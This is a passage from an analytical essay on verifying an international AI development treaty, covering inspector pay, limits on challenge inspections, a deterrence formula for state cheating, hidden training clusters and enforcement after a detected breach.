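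Recruiting inspectors would also be difficult, because AI companies would be keen to hire anyone good enough to inspect them. Inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### How much doubt to accept

No realistic number of visits would remove all doubt. The choice between three and seven test-ban inspections in 1963 was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept, and inspectors could also use any visit to spy. The argument over a complete ban continued afterwards. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and Daley recounts how opponents of a ban stressed the conditions in which this would work best, while supporters stressed its difficulty and the consequences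 of being caught. Both sides had real science to cite, but neither could use it to settle how much risk to accept.

Parshall likewise calls the detection goal for hidden chips "largely a political decision", and gives a rule for thinking about it. A rational government cheats only if:

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If a government thinks a secret model is worth nine times what it would lose from the penalty, the chance of being caught has to exceed 90 per cent to deter it. Inspectors who already visit thousands of sites can raise their chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent with only about 1.4 times as many visits.

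Foreign inspectors would have far fewer. MIRI's draft permits at most twenty challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites at short notice) in each country a year. If inspectors chose sites at random, forty visits over two years would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding one of the 131 hidden clusters in the earlier example. They would need leads from satellites, intelligence agencies or informants.

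The draft also requires the Executive Council's consensus for each challenge inspection, so the United States or China could block a visit to its own territory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have tended not to request such inspections when the suspected state has a powerful friend. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger a visit automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This is a good idea for declared sites with meters, if the parties can agree on the trigger and tolerate the false alarms. An undeclared site has no meter, but suspicious data from the power grid might trigger a visit instead.

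### Whether a party would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg consider meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime". They argue that an unscrupulous party gains twice by cheating, because it learns about the restricted technology while its law-abiding rival does not. They also cite the Treaty of Versailles, under which other governments knew that Germany was breaking the armament limits but lacked the political will to enforce them.

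The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* reaches a more hopeful conclusion about the technology. Even under pessimistic assumptions, it finds that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Daley aims to make "consequential cheating detectable early enough to answer". He does not expect anyone to prove that no cheating is taking place.

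A secret project also needs people to keep quiet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a hidden training network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that no government could be sure all of them would keep quiet. This is persuasive for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which Parshall estimates would take almost 34,000 clusters within MIRI's limits on chips and memory. But a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take fifteen, which a handful of trusted technicians could look after. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes without new technology, as Baker and colleagues point out, but the value of these programmes depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

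The reply to the sceptics is therefore strong for the largest projects but weak for those just above a low threshold. Whether this weakness matters depends on what a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can do, which will keep changing as algorithms improve.

The Versailles example raises a different problem, which is that parties may detect a breach and still fail to stop it. After the Americans found the radar near Krasnoyarsk, they needed six years to persuade the Soviet Union to give it up, and they could wait because the radar was unfinished. But a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could finish a training run in a month. Daley therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on the consequences, from extra inspections to the loss of market access.
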